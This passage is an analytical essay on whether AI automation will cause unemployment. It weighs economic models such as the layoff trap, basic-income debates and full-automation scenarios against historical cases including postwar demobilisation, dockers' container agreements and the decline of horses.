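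Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, are more optimistic. They prove that a competitive economy has a wage-maximising labour share, which depends only on the amount of capital per worker. They estimate that the actual share is above that level in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, so more automation should raise wages there. They also estimate that the falling labour share accounted for 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. The result is less certain if AI can replace people completely. In the *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) model, wages rise while AI and workers complement each other, even as income shifts to capital, but fall if AI is a perfect substitute for labour. A falling labour share is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that workers are getting poorer.

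Most task models assume that wages adjust until everyone who wants work at the going rate has it, so weaker demand for labour appears as lower pay rather than unemployment. Unemployment arises only with a further condition, such as wages that cannot fall, too little spending, or workers who cannot switch occupations. This limits what these models can show about the investment claim. They do imply that technology affects the wage at which full employment is possible, which counts against the view that technology has no bearing on the matter.

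Much then depends on whether new tasks keep arriving. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of American employment over the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, doubt that new tasks are really new. They point out that prompt engineering, a job that did not exist before generative AI, consists of deciding what output one wants, writing a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again, all of which people did before. If new jobs only combine old abilities in new ways, an AI with all of those abilities could take a new job as soon as somebody invents it. Past reinstatement is weak evidence about such an AI because it happened with machines that lacked most human abilities.

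### Why firms might automate too much

An economy can lose jobs to automation without automating too much. Automation is excessive only if it saves a firm more than it benefits firms and workers combined, and Acemoglu and Restrepo have suggested several reasons why this might happen.

Taxes can create such a gap. Suppose a worker would do a job for £100 and software would do it for £110, but the employer must pay £20 in payroll tax on the worker. The firm buys the software and saves £10, although the software uses £10 more in resources than the worker would. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argue that the American tax system favours automation in this way.

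High wages can have a similar effect. Suppose a worker earns £150 because of a strong union but could earn only £100 elsewhere, and a machine can do the job for £120. Automating the job saves the firm £30 but costs the worker £50, and it uses £120 of resources to free labour worth £100 elsewhere. The firm's saving comes out of the worker's pay, and firms looking for such savings will tend to automate the jobs where workers have bargained most successfully. Nasmyth's self-acting tools, which he introduced after the strikes of 1851, may be an early example.

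Acemoglu and Restrepo also worry about "so-so" automation, which displaces people but barely raises productivity. This is not over-automation by itself, because it still brings some gain. But the gain is too small to make up for the displacement, and even a modest tax advantage can make the whole project wasteful. They suspect that developers of new technology lean towards such products rather than tools that make workers more useful. This is close to the design claim, although a government could remove a bias that comes from the tax code without changing the profit motive.

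All these distortions could mislead even a firm with no competitors. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes one that arises only when firms compete.

### The layoff trap

The model has N identical firms that sell the same product, and each starts with one worker per task. A worker costs w and AI costs c, so automating a task saves s = w − c. Each further task is harder to automate than the last. A firm that automates a share α of its tasks pays installation costs of ½kα² per task it started with, where k measures the difficulty.

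Displaced workers recover a fraction η of their lost wages through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's product. Each automated task therefore removes

l = λ(1 − η)w

from the industry's sales. Since the firms sell identical goods at a single price, they share this loss equally, and the firm that did the automating bears only l/N of it.

A firm that automates slightly more gains s, but pays kα in extra installation costs and loses l/N in sales. It stops when the gain and the costs are equal, at

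α = (s − l/N) ÷ k.

If the firms decided together, they would count the whole of the lost sales and stop at

α = (s − l) ÷ k.

Suppose the wage is 1, AI costs 0.3, workers spend half their income on the product and displaced workers recover 30% of their pay. Automating a task then saves 0.7 and reduces total sales by 0.35. With seven firms and k = 1, the firm that automates the task bears only 0.05 of that 0.35, so each firm automates 65% of its tasks. The joint optimum is 35%. These figures are illustrative and were not estimated from data.

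The table shows the change in one firm's profit per £1,000 of its original wage bill, compared with its profit if no firm automates.

| | Other six firms automate 35% | Other six firms automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 35% | +£61 | −£29 |
| This firm automates 65% | +£106 | +£16 |

Whatever the others do, the firm makes £45 more by automating 65%. Since all seven firms reason the same way, each gains £16 instead of a possible £61. Workers lose too: their total income falls from £1,000 to £545, compared with £755 at the joint optimum. This is why the authors call the result a waste and not a transfer from workers to owners.

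Talking would not help firms limit automation in this model, although Rougeot described AI layoffs as a coordination problem. A firm that promised to automate only 35% would profit by breaking its promise. If six of the seven firms kept to a pact that maximised their joint profits, they would automate 40%, and the seventh would still automate 65%. Competition also worsens the problem. A monopolist would choose 35% because it would bear all the lost sales itself, whereas firms in an industry with thousands of competitors would choose almost 70%.

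The dismissal claim requires managers to be free to hold back, and the table also shows what that would cost. A firm that holds back alone loses the equivalent of 4.5% of its old wage bill, which a profitable company could survive but one with thin margins might not. Its restraint also does little for the workers at the other six firms.

Two assumptions make the trap look more damaging than it may be. First, the basic model assumes that every firm keeps producing the same quantity, so lost spending only lowers the price. Anyone who still has money can then buy more with it, but the authors don't count this benefit because they measure losses in money incomes. They concede a similar point when they discuss AI that raises output. Second, the model assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's product. Relaxing this assumption changes the result less than one might expect.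 If owners spend half their profits on the product, firms still automate about 61%.

Cheap AI also does not always widen the gap. In the most extreme version of the trap, AI has no installation costs and every firm replaces its whole workforce, although all of them would earn more if none did. This can happen only if the saving per task is smaller than the lost sales, which, with the other figures above, means that AI must cost more than 65% of the wage. If AI is much cheaper than that and easy to install, automating everything also maximizes the firms' joint profits, so by that standard they do not automate too much. Workers would still lose most of their income, but that is a problem of distribution that competition did not cause. In the model, however, AI that produces more per task than a person widens the gap, because each firm automates to take customers from its rivals and the gains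 cancel out.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge other limits. Their baseline model holds wages fixed. When they let wages fall as layoffs spread, firms have less reason to automate, but those that do still automate too much. The distortion disappears only if wages fall almost to the cost of AI, which would do little to help workers. The distortion can also reverse if displaced workers end up in better-paid jobs, so that η exceeds 1. Each layoff then eventually adds to the industry's sales, and firms automate too little because most of that gain goes to their rivals. The authors think this is unlikely, since displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

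They suggest looking for industries where mass layoffs coincide with falling profits, because cost-cutting technology should normally raise profits. They add that this would take faster and larger displacement than had occurred when they wrote in March 2026, and they describe their finding as a vulnerability rather than a crisis.

### What basic income does in the model

The paper attracted attention mainly because its abstract lists universal basic income among the policies that cannot eliminate the trap. In the model, a basic income adds the same amount to spending however many people firms dismiss. Every entry in the table therefore rises by the same amount, and automating 65% still earns a firm £45 more than automating 35%. A 25% tax on profits fails for a similar reason. It reduces the advantage to about £34, but automating 65% is still more profitable.

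A tax on each automated task changes the comparison each firm makes when deciding whether to automate. The right rate equals the part of the lost sales that falls on rivals, l(1 − 1/N), which is 0.30 in the example. This tax doubles the cost of AI, and each firm then chooses to automate 35% of its tasks.

A basic income could make the trap slightly worse. Higher spending raises profits, which may attract new firms, and each firm in a more crowded industry bears less of the damage it does. If the number of firms doubled to 14, they would automate 67.5%. The model also leaves out how the basic income is funded. A payroll tax would make workers more expensive relative to AI and push firms towards more automation.

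In *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*, Scott Santens, who campaigns for basic income, accepts that the trap is real but objects to how Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas treat basic income. He argues that they found no effect on behaviour because they defined basic income as something that cannot have one. He thinks their caveat that the result "should not be read as a verdict on all UBI ..." should have been the headline. In his view, a secure income lets people retrain, start businesses and hold out for better jobs. All of these would raise η, the share of lost income that displaced workers recover, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas themselves say that raising η shrinks the trap.

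He is right that the conclusion follows almost immediately from the definition, but the definition reasonably describes what the payment does directly. Suppose a worker earns £100 a day and everyone receives a basic income of £30. If she loses her job, her income falls by £100, from £130 to £30. With a £30 unemployment benefit instead, she would lose only £70. The basic income makes a layoff much easier to live through, but it does not reduce the income she loses, because she receives it whether or not she has a job.

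Santens's case therefore depends on how people behave once they have the payment, and the effects he lists don't all work in the same direction. Retraining would raise η if it led to better-paid work. Holding out for a better job lowers η while the person waits, and may raise it later. If people with a secure income won higher wages, automation would save firms more per job, and each lost job would remove more spending. With a wage of 1.1 in the example, the gap between what firms do and the joint optimum grows from 30 to 33 percentage points.

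But suppose he is right, and a basic income raises η from 0.3 to 0.65. The gap halves to 15 points, but only because the joint optimum rises from 35% to 52.5%. Firms automate slightly more than before, at 67.5%. This would probably not trouble Santens, who wants automation to go as fast as is safe and thinks the real problem is the rule that people get an income only by working. He would tax automation to pay people a dividend, not to slow it down. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do want to slow it down, but they also call basic income a complement to their tax. So the two sides disagree less about what a basic income does than about whether firms are automating too much.

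Santens also suggests that people with a secure income might pay extra for live music or handmade goods, which would create demand for human work. The model cannot represent this possibility because people and AI make identical products in it, so nobody has a reason to pay more for either.

### When interest rates cannot fall far enough

In the layoff trap, firms sell everything they make, though at a lower price. Fornaro and Wolf study an economy in which output itself can fall, because wages are slow to adjust. In their model, workers spend everything they earn, while owners of capital save more of any extra income because they value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it can buy.

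Suppose output is £100. Workers receive £60, and owners receive the other £40 and spend it on consumption and new capital. Automation then reduces the workers' share from 60% to 57%. If the central bank leaves the real (after-inflation) interest rate unchanged, owners in this model still consume and invest £40 in total. Output therefore falls to about £93, at which the owners' 43% share is worth £40. Workers receive £53. The economy could eventually have produced £110, but it produces less than it did before automation, and some people who want work cannot find it.

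This is Keynes's argument with a new cause for the shortfall in spending. As in the layoff trap, no firm considers that the workers it replaces are other firms' customers.

The central bank's obvious response is to cut interest rates. If it can keep everyone in work, the same automation produces a boom. Workers' consumption still falls at first, because they lose part of their share before output has grown much, but it later rises above its original level.

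Fornaro and Wolf see two obstacles, the first of which is inflation. When machines take over tasks, employers will keep everyone on only if real wages fall for a while. Since employers find it hard to cut wages in money terms, prices have to rise instead. A central bank could then face rapid productivity growth, a weak job market and high inflation together, and have to choose whether to support employment or bring inflation down.

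The second obstacle arises after firms have built the new capital. Their borrowing to build it initially pushes up the interest rate consistent with full employment, but once the building boom ends, workers' weaker spending pulls that rate below where it started. If it falls below the lowest rate the central bank can set, monetary policy cannot restore full employment, a situation economists call a liquidity trap. Low demand then discourages investment, so the economy also builds less capacity than it otherwise would.

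The authors do not predict such a slump or call it the most likely outcome. Their example also starts close to the trap. The real interest rate on bonds begins at about 0.5%, and they assume, for simplicity, that it cannot go below zero. With inflation at 2%, a central bank that cut its own rate to zero would bring the real rate down to −2%, considerably lower than the example allows.

As a remedy, they propose subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour. In their model, a subsidy that owners pay for raises workers' incomes and spending, and it holds down prices by making it cheaper for firms to employ people. They do not study basic income, but by the same logic, one financed by taxing owners should also raise spending, because it moves money to people who spend more of it. It would do less about inflation, because it would not make labour cheaper. A basic income could therefore reduce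 unemployment in this model even though it does nothing to stop over-automation in another.

This model supports the milder form of the investment claim, since the same advance in AI leads to a slump or a boom depending on how governments and central banks respond. But it contradicts the strict form, because the new technology alone raises unemployment if policy doesn't change.

### If AI can do all the essential work

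In Fornaro and Wolf's model, machines take over more of the work, but some tasks still need people. Korinek and Suh ask what happens as those tasks run out. They rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and assume that the limit of what machines can do rises steadily. For simplicity, they also assume that a unit of capital does the same amount of work as a unit of labour on any task both can do.

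While labour is scarce, it earns more than capital. It stops being scarce once the share of tasks that machines can do reaches

K ÷ (K + L),

where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, that happens at about 91%. So many workers are then competing for the remaining 9% of tasks that some do better by taking up work machines can also do, and everyone's wage falls to what a unit of capital earns.

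Wages can rise and then fall sharply on the way to that point. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with this much capital and tasks that depend heavily on one another, wages rise steeply until machines can do a little over 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before machines can do 91%. People who had seen only the rise would have excellent evidence that automation raises wages, but that evidence would not help them predict the fall.

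More investment can postpone the fall. With 100 units of capital per unit of labour, the threshold moves to 99%. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. Wages can rise forever if enough tasks always remain too complex for machines. A burst of automation that leaves many hard tasks unautomated can push wages down, but they recover once capital catches up. But if machines can eventually do everything, wages collapse however much people save. Wages collapse in both simulations with full automation, which takes 20 years in one and five in the other, even though output grows about ten times as fast as in the business-as-usual case.

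Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a milder-sounding conclusion. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, such as producing energy or food, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts. In his model, AI takes over all bottleneck work as computing power expands, though people may still do some of it. People may also keep much of the supplementary work, because the computing power has better uses. Nobody's wage can then exceed the cost of the computing power needed to replace them.

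Wages do not fall to zero, because computing power still has a cost, but they stop growing with the economy. If people's work is worth £1 trillion a year and computing produces another £1 trillion, the labour share of income is 50%. When computing produces £99 trillion, people still earn £1 trillion, but the labour share is 1%. In Restrepo's model, the labour share keeps falling towards zero.

He also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AI. If they did, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce as they used to and earn more. The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If people also need land or energy, the zone would have to outbid data centres for those resources. The result applies only to total wages, so workers whose skills become cheap to replicate can lose a great deal while others gain.

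The two results conflict less than they appear to. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, the wage under full automation is the same as when machines could do nothing. It collapses only from the much higher level it reached when people worked with plentiful capital. Restrepo's guarantee also uses an economy with no computing power as its baseline, so it does not rule out wages falling below today's level.

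Neither model has unemployment, because wages fall until everyone who wants work has it. In practice, a minimum wage might be higher than employers would pay, and many people might give up looking for work if wages fell that low. A basic income would make it easier for people to give up looking, and easier to accept low-paid work they enjoy.

In *You have been terminated*, Akar, Casalone and Zagler (2023) model robots that are perfect substitutes for workers and find that taxing the robots can slow the move to a fully robotic economy but cannot stop it. They describe this as an extreme case. They acknowledge that some human work would remain forever if some customers preferred goods made by people, as Santens expects, but they left this preference out to keep the mathematics manageable.

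While labour is scarce, each extra unit of capital makes workers more valuable, so a government that persuades owners to invest more helps raise the demand for labour. Once labour stops being scarce, output in Korinek and Suh's model is A(K + L), where A is the output of one unit of either capital (K) or labour (L). Another unit of capital then adds A to output and nothing to wages. Owners could then invest everything they have without improving anyone's prospects of a well-paid job, so the investment claim fails.

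Law would still matter a great deal. Korinek and Suh consider societies that reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge, and find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages rising even when machines can do everything. The economy would also be rich enough for a government to hire anyone who wanted to work and pay them well. The wages would come from taxes on capital, or from public ownership of it, rather than from the market value of the work. Restrepo suggests sharing the income from computing through a universal payment, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land.

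## Historical cases of large job shocks

McGaughey relies on history more than on models. His main case is Britain in 1945, which he uses to argue that governments have already absorbed bigger job shocks than any he expects from automation. In June of that year the country had 21.5 million workers. About 5.2 million were in the armed forces and another 3.8 million worked to supply them, so roughly 9.1 million, or 42%, had work that would end with the war. Yet unemployment stayed below 3% for the next quarter of a century.

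### Demobilisation after two wars

He contrasts this with the years after 1918. British unemployment came close to 18% by 1922 and was usually above 10% until the country rearmed. David Lloyd George, the prime minister, had promised "homes fit for heroes" but had no credible plan for jobs. The 1944 white paper set out a plan for the government to convert factories, arrange civilian orders for them, and sell off surplus military stock without disrupting trade. Parliament also gave most returning servicemen a right to their old jobs, usually for at least six months.

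The dates weaken this contrast. Most soldiers had left the army by the end of 1919, and unemployment was still low in 1920. It rose sharply in 1921, after the Bank of England raised interest rates to 7% and the government cut its spending. So the first demobilisation also went fairly smoothly while people were still buying, and mass unemployment came with the slump that followed. This fits Keynes's account of unemployment well, but it doesn't show that a lack of planning kept Britain from absorbing its soldiers.

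McGaughey's German example has a similar problem. Germany had 6 million soldiers to absorb in 1918 and a ruined economy, yet at first its unemployment rose less than Britain's or America's. He credits elected works councils, labour exchanges and new laws against unfair dismissal. But the German mark was losing value quickly, which made German exports cheap just as Britain was forcing its own prices down. The demobilisation decrees that made employers take soldiers back also pushed them to dismiss women.

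Roughly a million British women also left the workforce after 1945. Some wanted to, while others lost the wartime nurseries that had let them work. The unemployment figures leave out those who stopped looking for a job, but their departure can't explain much of the low unemployment, because by 1947 workers were so scarce that the government was appealing to women to come back.

Demand was unusually strong. The white paper referred to "houses to be built, shops to be filled", and households had saved for years because rationing left them little to buy. The government restrained demand in the late 1940s. Not all 9.1 million people had to move, since well over a million were still in uniform at the end of 1946.

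The main problem with comparing demobilisation to automation is that the end of the war moved workers into different jobs without reducing the labour needed to make things. A woman who had filled shells could make saucepans, and a saucepan took about as much labour to make in 1946 as in 1939. Automation reduces the labour needed to make each saucepan. Demobilisation is therefore strong evidence that a country with plenty of demand can move millions of people into different jobs within two or three years, which is faster than most forecasts of automation require, but much weaker evidence about an economy that needs fewer people for everything it makes.

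### The 2008 crisis and the pandemic

McGaughey also compares three countries hit by the same shocks at nearly the same time. These are his figures for the rise in the unemployment rate, in percentage points.

| | After the 2008 financial crisis | After the 2020 lockdowns |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.3 | 11.5 |
| Britain | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Germany | 0.8 | 0.9 |

He explains the differences by how easily employers can dismiss people. Most American employers can do so at will. British employers must give notice and redundancy pay, and German ones must also deal with works councils, which negotiated shorter hours and pay restraint in both crises. (His first American figure looks slightly high. He dates the rise from May 2008 to October 2009, when the official rate went from 5.4% to 10%, or 4.6 points.)

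The German result after 2008 is striking because output fell further in Germany than in the United States. One reason for the result was *Kurzarbeit*, or short-time work. An employer that is short of orders cuts hours instead of jobs, and the state replaces part of the lost take-home pay, normally 60%, or 67% for parents. A worker who takes home €2,000 a month and moves to half hours would get about €1,000 from the employer and €600 from the state. About 1.5 million Germans were on short-time work at the peak in 2009, and about 6 million in April 2020.

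In 2011, the economists Michael Burda and Jennifer Hunt looked for other explanations of the German result and found that employers had hired cautiously during the preceding boom, so they had fewer people to dismiss. Many also had working-time accounts, which let staff build up overtime in good years and take it as time off in bad ones. Spain is another reason not to explain everything by dismissal law. It strongly protected permanent employees, but its unemployment rate still rose from about 8% in 2007 to 26% in 2013, as a building boom collapsed and firms let temporary staff go.

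In 2020 Britain introduced a furlough scheme, in which the government paid 80% of an employee's wages, up to £2,500 a month, while the employer had no work for them. McGaughey reports that 8.8 million people were on the scheme at its peak and that it had cost £43 billion by October 2020, around 5% of the annual budget. The final bill was about £70 billion. He notes that the number of people claiming unemployment benefits rose by 2.1 million in two months, and thinks unemployment would have passed 10% without furlough. That is plausible, but the rise in claimants is poor evidence for it, since many claimants still had jobs and were claiming because their pay had fallen.

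Much of the gap between British and American unemployment in 2020 comes from how statisticians classify people. A British waiter on furlough counted as employed, while an American waiter sent home until his restaurant reopened counted as unemployed, on "temporary layoff". These layoffs account for nearly all of the rise in American unemployment between February and April 2020. Congress also added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, so many laid-off workers received more than they had earned at work. Both governments were supporting people who weren't working, but Britain paid them through their employers. Britain's approach has real advantages, since nobody has to apply for their old job again, but McGaughey's figures make the difference between the two countries look larger than it was.

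Both schemes also depended on the work coming back. A restaurant that reopens needs waiters, and it saves time and money if it still has the old ones. The call centre described earlier needs 50 agents instead of 100, and there is no date when it will need the other 50 again. Furloughing them would cost £4,000 a day for as long as it lasted. The £5,000 a day that the firm saves on wages could in principle cover this, but the payments would be a permanent income attached to jobs that no longer existed. Dockers on the American east coast won something very close to that.

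### Containers and the dockers' guarantee

Before containers, gangs of dockers loaded and unloaded ships by hand, one sack or crate at a time. A container is a steel box that holds around 25 tons, and a crane can lift it straight from ship to lorry. According to the website Waterfront Action, containers cut the dock work on a ship by 92%, from 11,088 hours to about 850. Unlike demobilisation, this job shock came from machinery replacing most of the labour in a task.

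On the west coast, the dockers' union expected mechanisation and agreed to it in exchange for money from employers. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers change working methods, bring in labour-saving devices and stop hiring "unnecessary men". If the two sides could not agree how many people a new method needed, the employer's number applied until an arbitrator ruled. Employers would pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million. Part of it would pay for benefits such as early retirement, and the rest would guarantee a minimum number of paid hours a week.

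The guarantee covered only fully registered men, and only if the new methods caused the loss of hours. The men got nothing from it if a recession reduced trade. If the fund ran short, everyone's payments would shrink in proportion.

Hardly anyone needed the income guarantee because trade boomed in the early 1960s, partly due to the Vietnam War. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* reports that $13 million was left in the fund when the agreement ended in 1966. The union paid it out as bonuses of $1,200 to each of 10,000 full-time dockers, and the next agreement dropped the guarantee. The first agreement shows that employers would pay for the freedom to mechanise. It provides little evidence of how well an income guarantee works when machines replace most jobs, because rising trade was still replacing the lost work.

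Containers then spread, and the union wanted the guarantee back. In 1971 about 15,000 dockers went on strike, mainly over who would pack and unpack containers, and closed the west coast ports for 134 days. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969–July 1975*, the most senior class of dockers got 36 paid hours a week and the class below them 18, but the employers capped their spending on this guarantee at $5.2 million a year. The employers also agreed to a tax of $1 a ton on containers that outsiders packed near the ports, but a federal court struck it down within months.

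New York's dockers got a more generous deal after more conflict. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology North Atlantic Longshoremen 1934-71* (1972) traces the conflict to 1958, when union members refused to handle containers that non-union workers had packed. Employers also wanted smaller gangs, and strikes over this and other issues repeatedly closed the ports. The contract that New York's dockers accepted in 1965 cut the standard gang from 20 men to 17 by late 1967 and guaranteed eligible dockers 1,600 hours of work or pay a year. After another long strike, the 1969 contract raised the guarantee to 2,080 hours, or 40 a week all year, while dockers in Philadelphia and Baltimore got 1,800 hours.

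The members had to be persuaded to accept the guarantee. In an interview for DiFazio's *Working Class Community of Informal Resistance* (1981), Anthony Scotto, who led the Brooklyn branch, recalled members calling it a sell-out. Other negotiators had wanted to guarantee 75% of the previous year's earnings, but Scotto pushed for a fixed number of hours, arguing that 75% of a bad year's earnings might be nothing.

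DiFazio also gives figures for the port of New York and New Jersey.

| | 1950s | Around 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Dockers | 48,000 | 12,000 |
| Hours worked a year | 46 million | 22 million |
| General cargo, tons a year | 22 million | 27 million |

The number of dock jobs fell by three-quarters, but total hours worked fell by only about half. In the 1950s, the average docker worked about 960 hours a year, since many were casual workers who turned up when they needed money. By 1980 the average was over 1,800, even though some men on the guarantee scarcely worked. At the old average, the remaining hours would have employed about 23,000 people. By that estimate, roughly 11,000 of the 36,000 lost jobs came from turning casual work into regular work, which both the union and the employers wanted.

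This supports the dismissal claim. The same technology would have let employers dismiss the dockers with nothing, but they paid them because the men could close the port. Several dockers told DiFazio that the shipping companies had offered the guarantee to buy peace. One said that without it "we would have never worked their ships". Manning also varied among ports that handled the same kind of container. *The Working Class* (Foster, 1986), a review of DiFazio's book based on this research, reports a minimum gang of six in Vancouver and eighteen in New York, while Montreal's employers used as few people as each job needed.

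The jobs still disappeared, but the agreements determined who bore the loss. Much of it fell on people who had never worked on the docks. New York closed its register to new dockers, so sons could no longer follow their fathers into the trade. Boston excluded anyone who entered the industry after October 1968 from the guarantee. Redundancy counts omit these people, just as they omit the applicants whom the call centre never hired.

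Foster puts the cost of the guarantee at $31,200 a year for each of up to 1,200 Brooklyn men, or up to about $37 million a year. Employers could afford this partly because they bargained as a group. In the layoff trap, a firm that keeps its workers loses out to rivals that do not, but here all the firms in a port paid under the same contract. The same problem still arose between competing ports. In 1984, The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the East Coast dock strikes* quoted port managers complaining that they were paying people they no longer needed, and reported that 12 shipping lines had left Boston since 1980. Philadelphia's employers had just won concessions on the guarantee.

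The trade site Air Freight News argues that west coast ports prospered because their union accepted machinery, while resistance held eastern ports back. That is probably part of the reason, but the Monitor lists other causes of the east's decline, including trade shifting to Asia, manufacturing moving south, and larger ships calling at fewer ports. Nobody has separated the effect of the guarantee from these other causes.

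### What the dockers did with the money

The New York scheme topped up a docker's wages and state benefits to a guaranteed minimum, as Mahoney, a US appeals court judge, explained in a case about it. If the minimum was $31,200 and a man earned $7,500, the plan paid him the other $23,700. If he doubled his earnings to $15,000, it paid $7,500 less and he was no better off. People sometimes describe the scheme as an early basic income, but a basic income would have let him keep both the payment and the extra wages, apart from tax.

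The dockers DiFazio studied also had to report to a hiring hall every working day, register at seven, and wait until about nine in case an employer needed them. Their seniority usually let them leave the available jobs to younger men, and they then had the rest of the day free.

DiFazio followed 35 of these men, who had worked on the waterfront for thirty or forty years. Unlike most sociologists of the time, he expected them to cope without work, and he found that they did. Most spent their time on family and neighbourhood life, and took on more of the housework and care of grandchildren. Some gambled for small stakes, and a few took second jobs. They missed the old gangs more than the work, and one said the men would go back at once if the gangs returned.

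DiFazio saw this as resistance to capitalism. Foster, also a Marxist, doubted that because the men's activities included card games and Republican Party politics. His criticism of the political interpretation is persuasive, but it doesn't undermine the more modest finding that these men did not fall apart when their work ended. They were also near retirement, on full pay, and still saw their friends every morning. DiFazio was the son and grandson of dockers, which helped him get the interviews and may have made him sympathetic. Evidence from 35 such men can't show what would happen to a 25-year-old living on a much smaller payment who had never had a job.

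### Who chose the machine tools

The container was a fairly obvious way to save labour. In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble studied a case in which engineers had a real choice between designs. The book remains the most detailed evidence for the design claim.

Machine tools cut metal into parts. After the Second World War, engineers developed two ways to automate them. With record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on tape, and the machine then repeated them from the tape. With numerical control, a programmer in an office calculated the path of the cutting tool from a drawing and put it on tape as code. General Electric had a working record-playback system by the late 1940s, but American industry adopted numerical control. The US Air Force paid to develop it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology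 and then bought the machines for its contractors.

Noble argued that managers liked numerical control because it moved decisions from the shop floor to the office, so machinists could not slow the work down. Engineers also preferred it because they understood the mathematics and distrusted the craft it replaced. Noble's account is better evidence than Babbage's opinions or Nasmyth's boasts about his tools, because Noble could point to a working alternative.

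Critics reply that numerical control won for technical reasons. The Air Force needed curved parts, such as wing panels, that no machinist could cut accurately by hand, so there would have been no accurate cut to record. A programmer could also correct a program without making the whole part again. These are good reasons for the aircraft industry's choice, but they apply less well to ordinary workshops that mostly cut simple parts, and Noble's argument is stronger there.

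The main customer was an air force, which also complicates the design claim. Noble's evidence shows that military money and managers' wish for control shaped the technology, sometimes at considerable expense. A firm that cared only about profit might have bought the cheaper machine. Once small computers became cheap in the 1970s, many profit-seeking firms gave programming back to the shop floor. Maryellen Kelley surveyed American plants in the 1980s and found machinists writing programs in many of them, especially small ones.

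Noble described a Norwegian state-owned arms maker at Kongsberg, where a strong union had bargained over new technology and machinists edited the programs for their own numerically controlled machines. The hardware was much the same as in America but the machinists' job was different, so the organisation of work depended on bargaining even after the choice of machine was settled. Record-playback would probably have cut the number of machinists too, since one skilled machinist's recorded work could run on many machines. The choice Noble studied affected who controlled the work more than how many people did it.

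### Cutting jobs without private owners

If machines lead to job cuts because of private owners, state enterprises in a planned economy should behave differently, and Soviet enterprises mostly did. They kept more workers than they needed because planners might raise their targets without warning, and spare workers were useful in the rush to meet a deadline. Managers gained little by cutting staff, since the ministry would normally take back the wages saved.

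In 1967 the Soviet authorities fixed the total wage fund of a chemical works at Shchekino, south of Moscow, for several years. If the works employed fewer people, managers could share part of the saving among the workers who took on the extra duties. For example, if 100 people each earned 100 roubles a month and the works managed without ten of them, it would save 1,000 roubles a month. Paying out half of that would give each of the remaining 90 a rise of about 5.6%. Over roughly a decade, Shchekino cut about 1,500 of its roughly 7,000 workers, while its output rose to about 2.7 times its earlier level.

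So even without shareholders, managers cut jobs because they and the remaining staff benefited, which is much the same reason managers elsewhere cut them. This counts against blaming private ownership as such. But it supports the dismissal claim, because the same managers had kept the extra workers for years while the rules gave them no reason to cut them. The experiment isn't a clean test of automation, since new equipment helped but much of the saving came from combining jobs and reorganising repairs.

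Few of the people who lost their posts became unemployed. The works had to help them find other jobs, many moved to its new units or to other local plants, and the Soviet economy was short of labour. McGaughey could reasonably cite this as redundancy without unemployment. However, labour was short partly because enterprises everywhere were hoarding it. The Soviet Union kept people in work by tolerating low output per worker, which the Shchekino experiment was meant to change.

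The attempt made little progress because ministries kept raising targets and taking back savings, at Shchekino and elsewhere, even though officials praised the method and told other enterprises to copy it. Managers learned that giving up spare workers might leave their enterprise worse off. An economy can evidently have as many jobs as its rulers want if they don't care what the jobs produce, but this is a less attractive version of the investment claim than McGaughey intends.

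### The horses

The United States had 26 million horses in 1915, 19 million in 1930 and 3 million in 1960. McGaughey emphasises how slow this decline was. Motor vehicles were better than horses at almost everything, and no laws protected horses from being replaced, yet their population took 45 years to fall by 88%. Horses live a long time, their owners had already paid for them, and the country had to replace stables with petrol stations. He expects driverless vehicles to spread slowly for similar reasons.

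Horse numbers fell by about 2% a year between 1915 and 1930, then by about 6% a year over the next three decades. A forecast made in 1930 from the earlier rate would have put the 1960 population at about 10 million, more than three times the actual number. The Model T was only part of the cause. Most horses worked on farms, so the decline also depended heavily on when farmers could get a good, cheap tractor.

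The earlier history is even less reassuring, because horses benefited from new technology at first. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee pointed out in 2015 that the number of American horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, while railways and the telegraph were spreading. Trains brought more goods to town, and horses carried them from the station. Wages follow the same pattern in Korinek and Suh's model, rising steeply before they collapse.

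Several things that slowed the change also don't apply to software. An office that already has computers needs no new roads or fuel stations to use an AI system, and it can cancel the subscription if the system works badly, so McGaughey's comparison is more useful for lorry drivers than for clerks.

Economists have compared workers to horses since at least 1983, when Wassily Leontief suggested that human labour could lose its importance in production as horses had. Gregory Clark later explained that owners would always have kept horses in work at some wage, but that wage was too low to pay for the horses' feed. A person's market wage could in principle fall below the cost of living in the same way if a machine could do everything the person did for less.

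McGaughey replies that "Humans, not horses, write laws", and that people enjoy one another's company. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people can own capital, so they can have an income even if their labour is worth little. People's enjoyment of company is a reason to think some jobs will survive, because customers will go on paying for a human being. Votes and capital could keep people fed and housed even if there were very few jobs, which is a good reason not to expect the horses' fate, but not evidence that employers will still want to hire.

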